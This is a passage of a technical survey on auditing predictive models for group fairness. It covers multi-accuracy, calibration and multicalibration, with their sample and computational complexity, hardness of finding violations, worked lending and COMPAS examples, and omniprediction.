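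An auditor can use the method to certify groups, which means stating that their error is within a tolerance, or to flag groups whose error is too large. Cherian and Candès limit the chance that even one certificate is false. For flags they use a weaker standard, limiting the expected share of false ones among all flags issued, because they consider a false flag less harmful than false reassurance. But a false flag could do serious harm to a company if it led to a public accusation, and in that case the auditor could apply the stricter standard to flags as well. The proof for flags also covers fewer cases. When groups overlap, it requires a measure that is always 0 or 1, such as whether a classification was wrong, so it does not cover f(x) − y, though Cherian and Candès expect the guarantee to hold more widely.

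One simulated test used a straight line fitted to data that became noisier from left to right, and computed upper limits on the squared error for every interval whose endpoints were multiples of 0.1. The limits were meant to hold for all intervals at once in 90% of trials. With the recommended version of the method, they did so in 84% of trials with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600, so the guarantee is only approximate for small datasets. At 1,600 cases, the recommended version certified 74% of the intervals that truly met an error standard of 0.5, compared with 38% for the version with simpler scaling.

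Groups that only just meet the standard are much harder to certify. In another simulation, Cherian and Candès examined prediction intervals designed to contain the outcome 90% of the time, and tried to certify the regions where they did so more than 90% of the time. Even with 1,600 cases, the method certified only about 6% of these regions. An auditor who sets the tolerance close to a system's actual error should expect many undecided groups.

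On income data from the 2018 American Community Survey, the expected share of false flags was at most 4.5% in every setting, below the guaranteed limit of 10%. It was this low partly because few groups are exactly at the threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

Cherian and Candès also audited COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. They used records on 6,781 people and compared groups defined by all combinations of race, sex and age band. Their method flagged nearly every group of under-25s for a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. ProPublica's analysis of the same data had reported a high false positive rate for African-American defendants, and Cherian and Candès traced that disparity to the younger defendants in that group. They also certified with 90% confidence that, among defendants labelled high-risk, the reoffending rate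 was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. A few thousand records can therefore support specific findings about intersecting groups, at least when the disparities are large.

### Checking a predictor and learning one

These figures are for checking an existing predictor. Building a good one or repairing a bad one may require much more data.

For multi-accuracy alone, learning a predictor that passes takes about as much labelled data as checking one. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an algorithm that learns a predictor satisfying any finite list C of tests to within ε from ln|C|/ε² cases, up to logarithmic factors. The number of cases needed for checking grows at the same rate. A developer with as much data as the auditor could therefore in principle have built a predictor that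 passes, given enough computing time.

Calibration makes learning harder because it depends on which cases receive the same score, and those scores are not fixed until learning ends. On its own it is easy to achieve, since a predictor that gives everyone the average outcome rate is calibrated. Combining it with group tests rules out such shortcuts and takes more data. Collina and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* that learning a multicalibrated predictor takes about ε⁻³ cases, and that no algorithm can do substantially better. In their hard example, the true rate rises in roughly 1/ε steps, and the groups are chosen so that a learner has to get nearly every step right. Estimating the rate at one step to within ε takes about ε⁻² cases, so estimating all of them takes about ε⁻³.

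The ε⁻³ rate applies when the list of groups grows as ε shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, a learner can divide the population into cells, one for each combination of group memberships, and predict the average in each cell. The number of cases this takes is proportional to ε⁻². But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 cells, so the method is practical only for short lists.

Calibrated multi-accuracy falls between multi-accuracy and multicalibration. Lu and colleagues show that a learner needs about ln|C|/ε² + ε^(−5/2) cases if the predictor may be randomized, meaning that it draws each prediction at random from a distribution that depends on the case. A deterministic predictor always gives the same case the same prediction, and learning one takes about ln|C|/ε² + (ln|C|)^(1/3) ε^(−8/3) cases. For small classes, this deterministic rate lies between the randomized rate and the rate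 for multicalibration. When ln|C| reaches about 1/ε, all three rates are of order ε⁻³.

| What the learner has to achieve | Cases needed for a small class | Factor when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-accuracy | ε⁻² | 4 |
| Calibrated multi-accuracy, randomized | ε^(−5/2) | 5.7 |
| Calibrated multi-accuracy, deterministic | ε^(−8/3) | 6.3 |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 8 |

The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they describe growth and cannot be read as sample sizes.

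A predictor with few distinct scores is easier to calibrate, but rounding to a few scores shifts the averages that multi-accuracy depends on. Randomness helps because a predictor that rounds up or down at random, with the right probabilities, keeps the mean prediction for each case the same. Randomness does not have this advantage for multicalibration, as Noarov and Roth proved by reaching the ε⁻³ rate with a deterministic predictor.

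A randomized predictor is awkward to audit because two identical people can receive different scores, and a rerun may not reproduce the same scores. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one that never has the outcome and one that always does. The predictor gives the first kind a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. A third of the cases that score 1/3 have the outcome, as do two-thirds of those that score 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. If we instead gave each kind of case just one of these two scores, the calibration error would be at least 1/6 however we chose them.

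Checking multicalibration can take less labelled data than learning it. Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² labelled cases are enough for a predictor with m different scores. For a system that sorts people into ten risk bands, m stays at ten however small ε is. If m instead grows like 1/ε, this bound also grows like ε⁻³.

### How far is the predictor from a good one?

So far, we have measured failure by the size of the violations. We could also ask how much the predictions would have to change to meet the condition exactly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok et al., 2022) introduced this idea for ordinary calibration, defining the distance as the smallest average change in the predictions that produces a calibrated predictor. This distance seems natural for an audit to report, since it describes the repair that a system needs.

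Derhake and colleagues prove that, in general, no finite sample is enough to estimate this distance for multicalibration. Their example has three equally common kinds of case and two overlapping groups. The predictor predicts 0.5 for every case, and s is a small number that the auditor does not know.

| Case | Group | True rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | A and B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
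| x₃ | B | 0.8 + s | 0.5 |

If s is zero, the true rate averages 0.5 in both groups. The predictor is multicalibrated and its distance is zero.

Now let s be slightly above zero. To be calibrated in A, a predictor must give x₁ and x₂ either their average, 0.5, or their true rates. To be calibrated in B, it must give x₂ and x₃ either their average, which is now 0.5 + s/2, or their true rates. Because x₂ belongs to both groups and can have only one prediction, and the two averages now differ, the predictor must give the true rate everywhere. This changes every prediction by at least 0.3, and the distance jumps from 0 to more than 0.3.

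An auditor would have to find out whether s is exactly zero. With a sample of a million cases, the auditor cannot distinguish zero from one in a billion, and for any larger sample there is a smaller s that the auditor cannot detect.

The size of the violation, unlike the distance, changes smoothly. The test for group B has a value of s/3, which shrinks to zero with s, so an auditor who reports it as zero when s is one in a billion makes a negligible error. The distance jumps because it is measured to predictors that meet the condition exactly, so the result is no objection to audits with a tolerance. But an auditor cannot conclude from a small measured violation that the system is nearly multicalibrated in this sense of distance.

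Derhake and colleagues report that the distance to calibrated multi-accuracy has the same defect. We can see this by adding a fourth, equally common case x₄ that belongs to neither group and has a true rate of 0.2. When s is zero, the constant prediction of 0.5 is right on average in A, in B and overall, so it satisfies calibrated multi-accuracy. When s is above zero, the group tests and the overall average require different predictions for x₁ and x₃ and equal predictions for x₂ and x₄. The only calibrated predictor that meets these conditions is again the true rate, at a distance of more than 0.3.

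The distance to plain multi-accuracy has no such jump; it changes continuously with the true rates because the multi-accuracy conditions are linear in the predictions. In both versions of the example, a very small change, raising the prediction for x₃ from 0.5 to 0.5 + s, makes the predictor multi-accurate. Derhake and colleagues give a linear program that computes the distance when the true average in each group is known, but they leave open whether auditors can estimate it with a feasible amount of data and computation.

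Even here, a predictor with small violations may need a large repair. Derhake and colleagues use the Fibonacci numbers to construct a predictor whose largest group violation is ε. Reducing the largest violation to ε/6 requires an average change of order ε × 1.27^k, where k is the number of groups. For 20 groups, 1.27^k is about 120.

Derhake and colleagues also propose a distance for multicalibration that has no jumps. It requires calibration in every intersection of the groups as well as in the groups themselves. An auditor can estimate it at least roughly when there are only a few intersections and each is large enough, but with many groups the auditor won't have enough data. In their example, a predictor always outputs 0.5, and the auditor wants to know whether every outcome is a coin toss or whether each kind of case has a fixed outcome, half of them yes and half no. The distance is 0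 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, but the auditor can't tell them apart until the same kind of case appears twice. With k groups, this takes on the order of 2^(k/2) cases, or about a million for 40 groups.

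## Can every violation be found in reasonable computing time?

The amount of data an audit needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. Computing time can grow in proportion to the number of tests, because the auditor has to search them for one that the predictor fails. The data can therefore contain ample evidence of a violation that the auditor can't find in reasonable time.

If the class is small, the auditor can check every test. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.7 million groups defined by four conditions, such as living in a rural area, being over 60, renting and having no previous loan. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 94,000 cases are enough to estimate the results of all these tests to within 0.02. Checking every case against every group takes about 350 billion simple steps, or a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

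Now suppose that a group can have any number of conditions. Each feature can be required, excluded or ignored, which gives 3^50 groups, or about 7 × 10^23. The audit needs 293,000 cases, only about three times as many as before, but a computer that checked a billion groups per second would take 23 million years to check them all.

Halfspaces are another class that is too large to enumerate. A halfspace is the group of cases whose weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, such as applicants who score above the cut-off in a points system. With 50 numerical features, halfspaces can divide a sample of 100,000 people in about 10^186 ways, although their VC dimension is only 51.

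The threshold makes this search hard. Without it, the test function is the weighted sum itself, and the auditor only has to multiply the error by each feature and average the results. These 50 averages give the weights with the largest violation for a fixed sum of squared weights.

### Auditing as a learning problem

Whether a faster search exists for a given class depends on a problem called weak agnostic learning. The learner receives cases with labels of +1 or −1. The correlation of a function c with the labels is the average of c(x) times the label. If some function in the class has a correlation of at least ρ, the learner must return a function with a correlation of at least τ, where τ is positive but may be much smaller than ρ. The learning is "agnostic" because no function in the class has to fit the labels well, and "weak" because the result only has to be somewhat better than guessing.

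In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing for statistical parity is equivalent to this problem. They measure a violation by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. Suppose a bank approves 50% of all applicants but 70% of those in a group that makes up 20% of applicants. The violation is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04.

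We can predict the bank's decisions by guessing "approved" for members of this group and "rejected" for everyone else. The guess is right for 70% of members and 55% of the others, which makes 58% overall. In general, if the bank approves half of all applicants, a group with a violation of v lets us guess correctly with probability 1/2 + 2v. (If the group's approval rate is low, we reverse the guesses.) Conversely, a group whose membership predicts the decisions better than chance must have a violation. The same argument covers false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people whose true outcome is negative.

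Because of this equivalence, hardness results for learning also apply to auditing. Anyone with a difficult learning problem could present its labels as a bank's decisions, and a fast audit would then solve the problem. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations for which no algorithm can audit halfspaces, or groups with any number of conditions, in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size.

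The same reasoning applies to multi-accuracy in both directions, although their theorem does not mention it. An auditor with a weak agnostic learner can give it the error f(x) − y as the label. Each test's value is then its correlation with the labels, so the learner returns a witness whenever the class contains a large enough violation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use essentially this method to search for violations of multicalibration. They take each predicted value in turn and set the labels of all cases with other predictions to zero.

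The other direction can be shown with a predictor that answers one half for every case. Its error is −1/2 if the event happened and +1/2 if not, so a test's value is, apart from its sign, half the test's correlation with the outcomes coded as +1 and −1. An auditor who could always find this predictor's violations could therefore solve every weak agnostic learning problem for the class. This means that finding violations can be computationally hard even when the predictor is trivial.

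A search method that works for large violations may be useless for smaller ones. Casacuberta and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a learner that works only when some function in the class has a correlation of at least α cannot, in general, be turned into one that works for weaker correlations. Such a learner is enough to achieve multi-accuracy at tolerance α, but in general not below α/2. So an auditor whose method reliably finds violations of 0.1 cannot assume that running it more often will make it reliable at 0.02.

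### Halfspaces under ideal conditions

The theorem by Kearns and colleagues shows only that hard populations exist, so audits might still be easy on well-behaved data. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, studied a population whose features are independent and normally distributed. They proved that auditing halfspaces for statistical parity is hard even for this population, if a problem called Learning With Errors is hard.

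In this problem, someone chooses a secret list of weights and publishes many random cases, each with the weighted sum of its features. The sums contain a little noise and wrap around like the hours on a clock. The task is to distinguish these sums from random numbers. Nobody has proved that this is hard, but the assumption is widely used. Huang and Juba write that disproving it would be a significant breakthrough (*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, 2026).

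We can turn this into an auditing problem by labeling a case "yes" if its sum falls in the first half of the clock face and "no" otherwise. The labels then alternate across thin parallel bands of the population, which lie at right angles to a secret direction. If we treat the labels as outcomes and the predictor outputs one half for everyone, the size of each group's multi-accuracy test equals its parity violation, because half the outcomes are "yes". The hardness result therefore covers both criteria.

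The halfspace that exposes the error is easiest to see in Huang and Juba's version of the proof. It contains everyone on one side of the centre, measured along the secret direction. Within it, "yes" and "no" bands alternate, starting with "yes". Because a normal distribution thins out away from the centre, each "yes" band contains slightly more people than the "no" band after it. If the bands are a fifth of a standard deviation wide and the noise is negligible, this surplus gives the test an absolute value of about 0.02. Someone who knew the direction could confirm this with a few thousand cases. To everyone else, the outcomes look like coin tosses, and an efficient method for finding the direction would solve Learning With Errors.

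Under this assumption, Hsu and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a halfspace with even a small fraction of the largest violation. With d features, this holds whether the fraction is 1/d, 1/d² or any other fixed power of 1/d. A polynomial-time algorithm also cannot decide whether a violated halfspace exists, because it could then distinguish the bands from coin tosses.

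Hsu and colleagues also found that auditors can approximately search the class of homogeneous halfspaces when features are normally distributed. A halfspace is homogeneous if its boundary passes through the centre of the population, so it contains exactly half of all people. Among groups of equal size, the violation is a linear function of how often membership matches the label, so an algorithm that learns to predict the labels also finds the violation. Such an algorithm exists for this class, and for any fixed ε, it finds in polynomial time a group whose violation is within ε of the largest.

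The number of cases required rises steeply as ε shrinks, because it is d raised to a power that grows with 1/ε. Hsu and colleagues do not specify this power. If it were only 1/ε, then 50 features and an ε of 0.1 would require 50^10 cases, or about 10^17. The algorithm is therefore important in theory but not yet practical.

Huang and Juba have since shown that, even for homogeneous halfspaces, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) of the largest violation, for any c above zero, if Learning With Errors is as hard as researchers believe. An auditor can keep the same tolerance as the number of features, d, grows, but cannot tighten it even at this slow rate. Like the earlier results, this one describes growth and leaves out constants, so we cannot use it to determine whether a tolerance of 0.02 is feasible with 50 features.

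### Testing the data first

The algorithm for homogeneous halfspaces is also a weak basis for a certificate because its guarantee assumes normally distributed features. No finite sample can prove that a population has exactly this distribution, and if the assumption is wrong, the algorithm may miss a violation without warning.

Hsu and colleagues point to a solution in work on learning algorithms from 2023. The algorithm does not need the features to be exactly normal; it relies on certain properties of the data, and an auditor can check those. The audit then has three possible results:

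- The data fails the check, and the auditor can certify nothing with this method.
- The data passes, and the search finds a violated group.
- The data passes, and the search finds nothing. The auditor can then certify that no homogeneous halfspace has a violation above the stated size, whether or not the features are truly normal.

How often this helps depends on the data. One natural check compares averages of powers of the features with those of a normal distribution. The fourth power averages 3 for a normal feature with mean 0 and variance 1, but only 1 for a yes-or-no attribute that splits the population evenly and is scaled to the same mean and variance. Most datasets about borrowers or patients contain such attributes and would fail the check.

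### What works on real data

Real outcomes are unlikely to alternate in thin bands along a secret direction, and learning algorithms often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. The equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each population separately, so a method that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit well on it.

Kearns and colleagues tested this with linear regression as a fast substitute for a true search over halfspaces. They used it to train classifiers on a community crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and the classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across the groups defined by the halfspaces.

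But regression is not guaranteed to find a violation, and it fails on the bands. The halfspace along the secret direction has a test value of about 0.02 there, but the weighted sum with the same weights has a value below 10^−50. Regression looks for weighted sums, so it would return weights that reflect only noise in the sample.

When groups are defined by conditions, an exact search can cover far more of them than an auditor could comfortably list. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) uses mixed-integer optimisation, a general method for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, to find the group whose share differs most between two populations, such as people who earn more than $50,000 a year and people who earn less. Each possible condition has a variable that is 1 if the condition is part of the group's definition and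 0 if not. The solver explores combinations in branches and drops a branch once a bound shows that no group in it can beat the best one found so far.

The method was tested on ten US census datasets with 3 to 14 protected attributes. The number of possible groups ranged from about 1,200 to more than five billion. With a ten-minute limit per run, the solver found the best group in all but 13 of 250 runs, and the exceptions came from datasets with many attributes and many cases. Two rule-learning heuristics were less reliable, and their results varied between runs even on the full datasets.

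An auditor could use the same formulation for multi-accuracy by maximising the sum of f(x) − y over the group's members, then repeating the search with the signs reversed. The worst-case results still apply, so the solver will fail on some datasets, but the auditor will know because the run will end without a proof that the group it found is the best.

### Finding a violation and ruling one out

A witness that holds up on fresh data proves a violation, even if it came from a rough heuristic or a customer's complaint. A search that finds nothing proves there is no violation only if it accounts for every function in the class. A heuristic search does not, so if it finds nothing, the predictor has passed only an audit by that heuristic.

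More computing time does not necessarily close this gap. If a heuristic looks for the wrong kind of pattern, as regression does with the bands, it can miss the violation however many samples it uses. An auditor also cannot rely on a quick summary statistic to rule out violations without a search, because even deciding whether a violation exists is hard for halfspaces.

Even an exact solver may miss a violation. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers gain some of their speed from rounding and from complex rules for dropping branches, and that either can make a solver wrongly report that no solution exists. Researchers are working on solvers that record their steps so that a separate program can check them, but in 2024 Hsu and colleagues described making such solvers fast enough as an open challenge. Němeček and colleagues, by contrast, treat the solver's optimum as a guarantee for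 all groups. That assumption is reasonable for routine audits, and safer than trusting a heuristic that provides no bound. If a certificate depends on the absence of violations, however, an independent check of the solver's result would be worth the extra time.

When no exact search is feasible, an auditor can still test the heuristic search by shifting the predictions for a randomly chosen group by a known amount and checking whether the search recovers that group. If the search misses many of these planted errors, its failure to find real ones is only weak evidence that none exist. If it finds nearly all of them, the auditor has some evidence against violations of the same kind and size, but none against patterns that were not planted.

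## Which errors can a multi-accurate predictor still make?

Even if an auditor with unlimited data and computing time establishes that a predictor is exactly multi-accurate for a class C, individual predictions can still be badly wrong. Multi-accuracy only requires the errors to cancel within each group in C, as they did for the lender's four single-attribute groups. How much harm the remaining errors do depends on the class and on whether the predictor is also calibrated.

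### Predictions that separate no one

The easiest way to pass is to predict the overall outcome rate for everyone. Each group's test value is then the group's share of the population times the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate. Suppose 20% of borrowers default and the tolerance is 0.02. A flat prediction of 20% passes the test for any group that makes up a tenth of borrowers, unless more than 40% of that group default. An auditor could test a thousand such groups without finding a violation, even though the predictions don't separate safe borrowers from risky ones.

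An error is harder to notice when the predictor gives every member of a group the same prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that concentrates on customers outside a disadvantaged community, where a bank has more to gain, and assigns everyone in the community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictor is both accurate on average and calibrated within the community. The bank still turns away members who would have repaid, and an auditor can detect the error only with a test function that picks out those members.

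On its training data, a fitted logistic regression is exactly multi-accurate for the class of its own features. Fitting chooses the weights that minimise the log loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is zero, and for a feature c that derivative is E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]. Gopalan and colleagues prove this for a wider family of regressions, in which a penalty of strength α on the weights gives a tolerance of α. An auditor who tests such a model only against the features it was trained on learns little beyond whether the fit carries over to new cases.

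Even a class containing every function of x can miss some errors, because people with identical records can have different prospects. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) gives the example of a genome, which identifies nearly everyone but contains too little information to determine whether a person will repay a loan. An error that no function of x can detect may be obvious once the data include another variable.

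### When averages limit classification errors

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which multi-accuracy does limit the share of wrong decisions in a group. Let S be a group with at least a share γ of the population. Code the outcomes of its members as −1 if the event happened and +1 if it did not, and use 0 for everyone outside S. If some test function in C differs from these coded labels by at most τ on average over the population, then

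error in S ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ,

where the error is the classification error, as in the do-no-harm bound.

In the proof, multiplying f(x) − y by the coded label gives the size of the error, |f(x) − y|, for members of S and zero for everyone else. The average of this product is at most α + τ, because multiplying by the test function instead gives an average of at most α, and switching multipliers changes the average by at most τ. The rounded prediction is wrong only if |f(x) − y| is at least one half, which explains the factor of 2.

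This condition is demanding because C has to contain a nearly perfect classifier for the group, although the auditor need not know which test function comes close. For example, a group might make up a tenth of the population, with a tolerance of 0.005 and a test function that is zero outside the group and mislabels 2.5% of its members. Each wrong label differs from the right one by 2, so τ is 0.005, and the bound on the predictor's error is 20%. In general, the bound is four times the test function's error rate in the group plus 2α/γ.

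A rich class may contain a function that predicts the label accurately when the task is detecting gender from photographs, but not when the task is predicting loan default. If every member of a group has a 20% risk of default, no function of x does better than predicting "will repay" for all of them, which is wrong for 20%. The bound on the multi-accurate predictor's error in that group is then at least 80%.

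### A multi-accurate predictor no better than a coin

In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta and colleagues ask what follows if C contains a moderately good test function instead of a nearly perfect one. They measure how good a test is by its correlation with the outcomes, which are coded as +1 or −1. A yes-or-no test with correlation a is right in a fraction (1 + a)/2 of cases, so a test with correlation 1/2 is right 75% of the time.

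The paper's first example uses a majority vote, here translated into lending. Applicants may have a steady job, savings and a guarantor, each independently with probability one half. They repay exactly when they have at least two of the three. The lender's model applies this rule but treats applicants with a guarantor as having none, and vice versa.

| Job and savings | Guarantor | Repays | Predicted probability of repaying |
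|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes or no | Yes | 1 |
| Neither | Yes or no | No | 0 |
| One of the two | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| One of the two | No | No | 1 |

Each row describes a quarter of the applicants. Let C contain every function of job and savings. Among applicants with one of the two, half repay and the average prediction is one half, so the model is exactly multi-accurate for C. But the repayment rate is one half whether the prediction is 1 or 0, so no threshold or other transformation of the score can predict repayment better than a coin toss. A loan officer who ignored the model and approved everyone with a steady job would be right 75% of the time.

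Adding the guarantor field to the class C would expose this mistake, but other errors can go undetected even with much richer classes. Take a yes-or-no test c from C, coded as +1 and −1, that splits the population in half, and a hidden pattern g, coded the same way, that no test in C can distinguish from coin tosses. Let the true rate be (2 + c + g)/4 and the prediction (2 + c − g)/4. The two differ by g/2, which no test in C can detect. The predictions are 0, 1/2 and 1, and half the cases at each score have the outcome, although predicting from c alone would be right 75% of the time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a pattern exists for any class of efficiently computable tests. An ordinary model is unlikely to contain one by accident. A coding error like the lender's is far more plausible, and the auditor will miss it if the class leaves out the affected field.

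### Above a correlation of one half

If the best test has a correlation above 1/2, a multi-accurate predictor must carry some information. Let the user make a randomised decision, saying yes with probability f(x). Because the predictor is multi-accurate, the test's correlation with 2f(x) − 1 equals its correlation with the coded outcomes, a. Averaging the two gives

a = E[c(x)(y + f(x) − 1)] ≤ E|y + f(x) − 1|.

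The last expression is the average over all cases of f(x) when the event happens and 1 − f(x) when it does not, which is the probability that the randomised decision is right. The decision is therefore right in at least a fraction a of cases, so its correlation is at least 2a − 1. If the best test has a correlation of 0.8 and is right 90% of the time, the randomised decision has a correlation of at least 0.6 and is right at least 80% of the time. At a = 1/2, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss, as in the majority example. A tolerance of α lowers the guaranteed correlation by 2α.

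Most lenders don't randomise; they approve applicants who score above a cut-off. The introduction to the paper by Casacuberta and colleagues states the result for a cut-off at one half, but the theorem and proof concern the rescaled score 2f(x) − 1, which corresponds to the randomised decision. The guarantee for a fixed cut-off is weaker. Suppose 90% of applicants repay, so that "approve everyone" has a correlation of 0.8. A predictor gives about 20% of applicants a score of 0.49 and the rest a score of 1, which makes the average prediction 90%, and all the defaulters are among those who score 1. A cut-off at one half then wrongly refuses 20% of applicants and wrongly approves another 10%, so it is right only about 70% of the time and has a correlation of 0.4. This is the worst case for yes-or-no tests. If the best test has a correlation of a, a cut-off at one half guarantees a correlation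 of only 3a − 2, which is positive only when a is above 2/3.

### What calibration adds

The predictors in both examples are badly calibrated. In the majority example, half the applicants with a score of 1 default. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that thresholding a predictor at one half gives a correlation of at least a − 4α if the predictor is both multi-accurate and calibrated overall. When both conditions hold exactly, the thresholded predictor is at least as good as the best test in the class.

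The proof uses calibration and multi-accuracy in different steps. If a predictor is calibrated, a case with score v has the outcome with probability v, so among cases with that score, thresholding at one half gives decisions whose correlation with the outcomes is |2v − 1|. Decisions are therefore good when scores are far from one half. Calibration alone does not ensure this, since a constant prediction of one half is calibrated if half the cases have the outcome. Multi-accuracy rules out that constant prediction when a test correlates with the outcomes, because the test must correlate equally with the scores. If that correlation is a, the average of |2f(x) − 1| must be at least a.

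With a tolerance of 0.02 for both conditions, a best test with a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.72, which means at least 86% of decisions are right instead of 90%. If the best test has a correlation below 0.08, nothing is guaranteed.

Calibration also strengthens an older theorem about hard problems. Suppose every function that combines a limited number of tests from C is wrong on at least a share δ of cases. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan used a multi-accurate predictor to find a share δ of the population on which no single test does noticeably better than guessing. With calibration and a reweighted form of multi-accuracy, Casacuberta and colleagues find a share 2δ. No general result can guarantee a larger share, because a function that guesses on this part of the population and is right everywhere else is wrong on exactly δ of all cases.

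However, the guarantee for thresholds applies to the population as a whole, so a single group can still do very badly. In the next example, each row is a quarter of the population.

| Group | Prediction | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |

As in the earlier example with groups A and B, the predictor is multi-accurate for both groups and calibrated overall. Thresholding its scores at one half gives the right decision for 60% of the population, which is better than any decision based on group membership alone. But it is right for 90% of group B and only 30% of group A, whose members are scored in reverse order. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires the predictor to be calibrated within group A. Gopalan and colleagues left open whether calibrated multi-accuracy has any of the fairness properties that make multicalibration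 attractive, and this example shows one that it lacks.

### The three tiers

| Condition | Guarantee for decisions | Known bound on learner calls |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-accuracy | Randomised decisions reach a correlation of 2a − 1 | 1/σ² |
| Calibrated multi-accuracy | Thresholding is as good as the best test over the whole population | 1/σ² |
| Multicalibration | In addition, decisions in each group are as good as treating all its members alike | 1/(α²σ⁴) |

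The last column gives upper bounds from Gopalan and colleagues, up to constant factors, on how many times a developer has to run a weak agnostic learner to build such a predictor. σ is the correlation the learner guarantees for the functions it returns. If α and σ are both 0.1, the bounds are of order 100 for the first two conditions and a million for multicalibration. Better algorithms may narrow this gap.

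Calibrated multi-accuracy takes little computation because a developer can alternate between two simple corrections, one for the worst violation in C and one for calibration. Each correction lowers the squared error, so the process cannot return to an earlier predictor. Gopalan and colleagues implemented it in fewer than 100 lines of Python with standard regression and calibration tools. Multicalibration takes more computation because the developer also has to correct errors at predicted values that few cases receive. However, each tier needs more labelled data than the one before, for developers and auditors alike.

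### One predictor for many decisions

Some mistakes usually matter more to users than others, but correlation treats them all alike. Users may not even know how much a mistake will matter when the developer trains the model. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a retailer who forecasts demand in each store and sells an item for one dollar. How much to stock depends on the wholesale price, which changes daily, so the retailer wants one forecast that works at every price.

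An omnipredictor meets this need for a whole family of loss functions. A loss function ℓ(y, t) gives the cost of action t when the outcome is y. Let k(v) be the action with the lowest expected loss if the event has probability v. A predictor f is an omnipredictor when, for every loss in the family and every rule c in C,

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

The user looks up the best action for each prediction, with no further training, and does about as well as they would with the best rule in C for that loss.

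The proof in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* uses an imaginary world in which each outcome occurs with probability f(x). The predictor is exactly right in that world, so acting on it is at least as good as following any rule. To carry this conclusion over to the real world, Gopalan and colleagues need the average loss from acting on the predictions to be nearly the same in both worlds, and likewise the average loss from following each rule c.

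Let D(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the extra loss from action t if the event happens rather than not. Replacing simulated outcomes with real ones changes the average loss of rule c by E[D(c(x))(y − f(x))]. This is a multi-accuracy test with D(c(x)) as the test function, so the tests an auditor has to run depend on the loss function. For someone who chooses action k(f(x)) based on the prediction, the change is E[D(k(f(x)))(y − f(x))]. Here the test function depends only on the predicted value, so the change is zero if the predictor is calibrated.

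Suppose a lender loses 4 units by approving an applicant who defaults and 1 unit by refusing one who would have repaid. The best policy is to approve applicants whose predicted default risk is below 20%. D, the loss if the applicant defaults minus the loss if they repay, is 4 for approval and −1 for refusal. The test derived from any approval rule is therefore 5 times the indicator of the approved group, minus 1. If C contains that indicator and the constant function, the auditor needs no new tests. The same holds for every bounded loss when the rules are yes-or-no.

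The tolerance α has to be set with the size of the losses in mind. With α = 0.02 for both conditions, the average loss of the rule can shift by up to 0.12 and that of the predictor's own decisions by up to 0.08. Acting on the predictions could therefore lead to an average loss per applicant 0.20 units higher than the best rule's, in a population where refusing everyone gives an average loss of 0.80.

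Graded rules can require additional tests. With squared error or the loss used in logistic regression, D is a straight line, so testing the original class is still enough. For other losses that change gradually with the action, the auditor can divide the range of each c into narrow bands and test the indicator of each band. If these losses are also convex, meaning they curve upwards, the auditor can instead test for multicalibration on the original class.

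A good omnipredictor can still report inaccurate probabilities. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta and colleagues start from the constant prediction of one half in the parity example and raise it to 1 for every case where the event happens. Moving predictions towards the truth cannot increase the loss, so the result is still an omnipredictor, but its average prediction is 75% for an event that happens half the time. A company that shows its system leads to good decisions has therefore not shown that the system's probabilities are right, even on average.

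Calibrated multi-accuracy is thus stronger than good decisions require, and *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that it also takes more data to learn. Casacuberta and colleagues reply that the gap arises only when calibration is measured by expected calibration error, and that weaker measures can suffice. Noarov and Roth, for example, combine multi-accuracy with threshold calibration.

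### Choosing a condition for each use

Multi-accuracy is enough when the user needs only totals, as an insurer does when setting aside reserves for each region. Errors on individual customers don't matter for this purpose if they cancel within each region.

For decisions at a threshold, the auditor should require calibrated multi-accuracy, with tests derived from the relevant losses. If the threshold is fixed and known, the auditor can check the average error above and below it instead of full calibration, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the prediction falls. Running both checks within every group catches the reversal in group A. With 1,000 groups, this means 2,000 tests, but by Hoeffding's inequality the number of cases needed rises only from about 53,000 to 56,000. If the threshold moves with interest rates or prices, the auditor should check calibration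 at every score, and within each group if decisions there matter separately.

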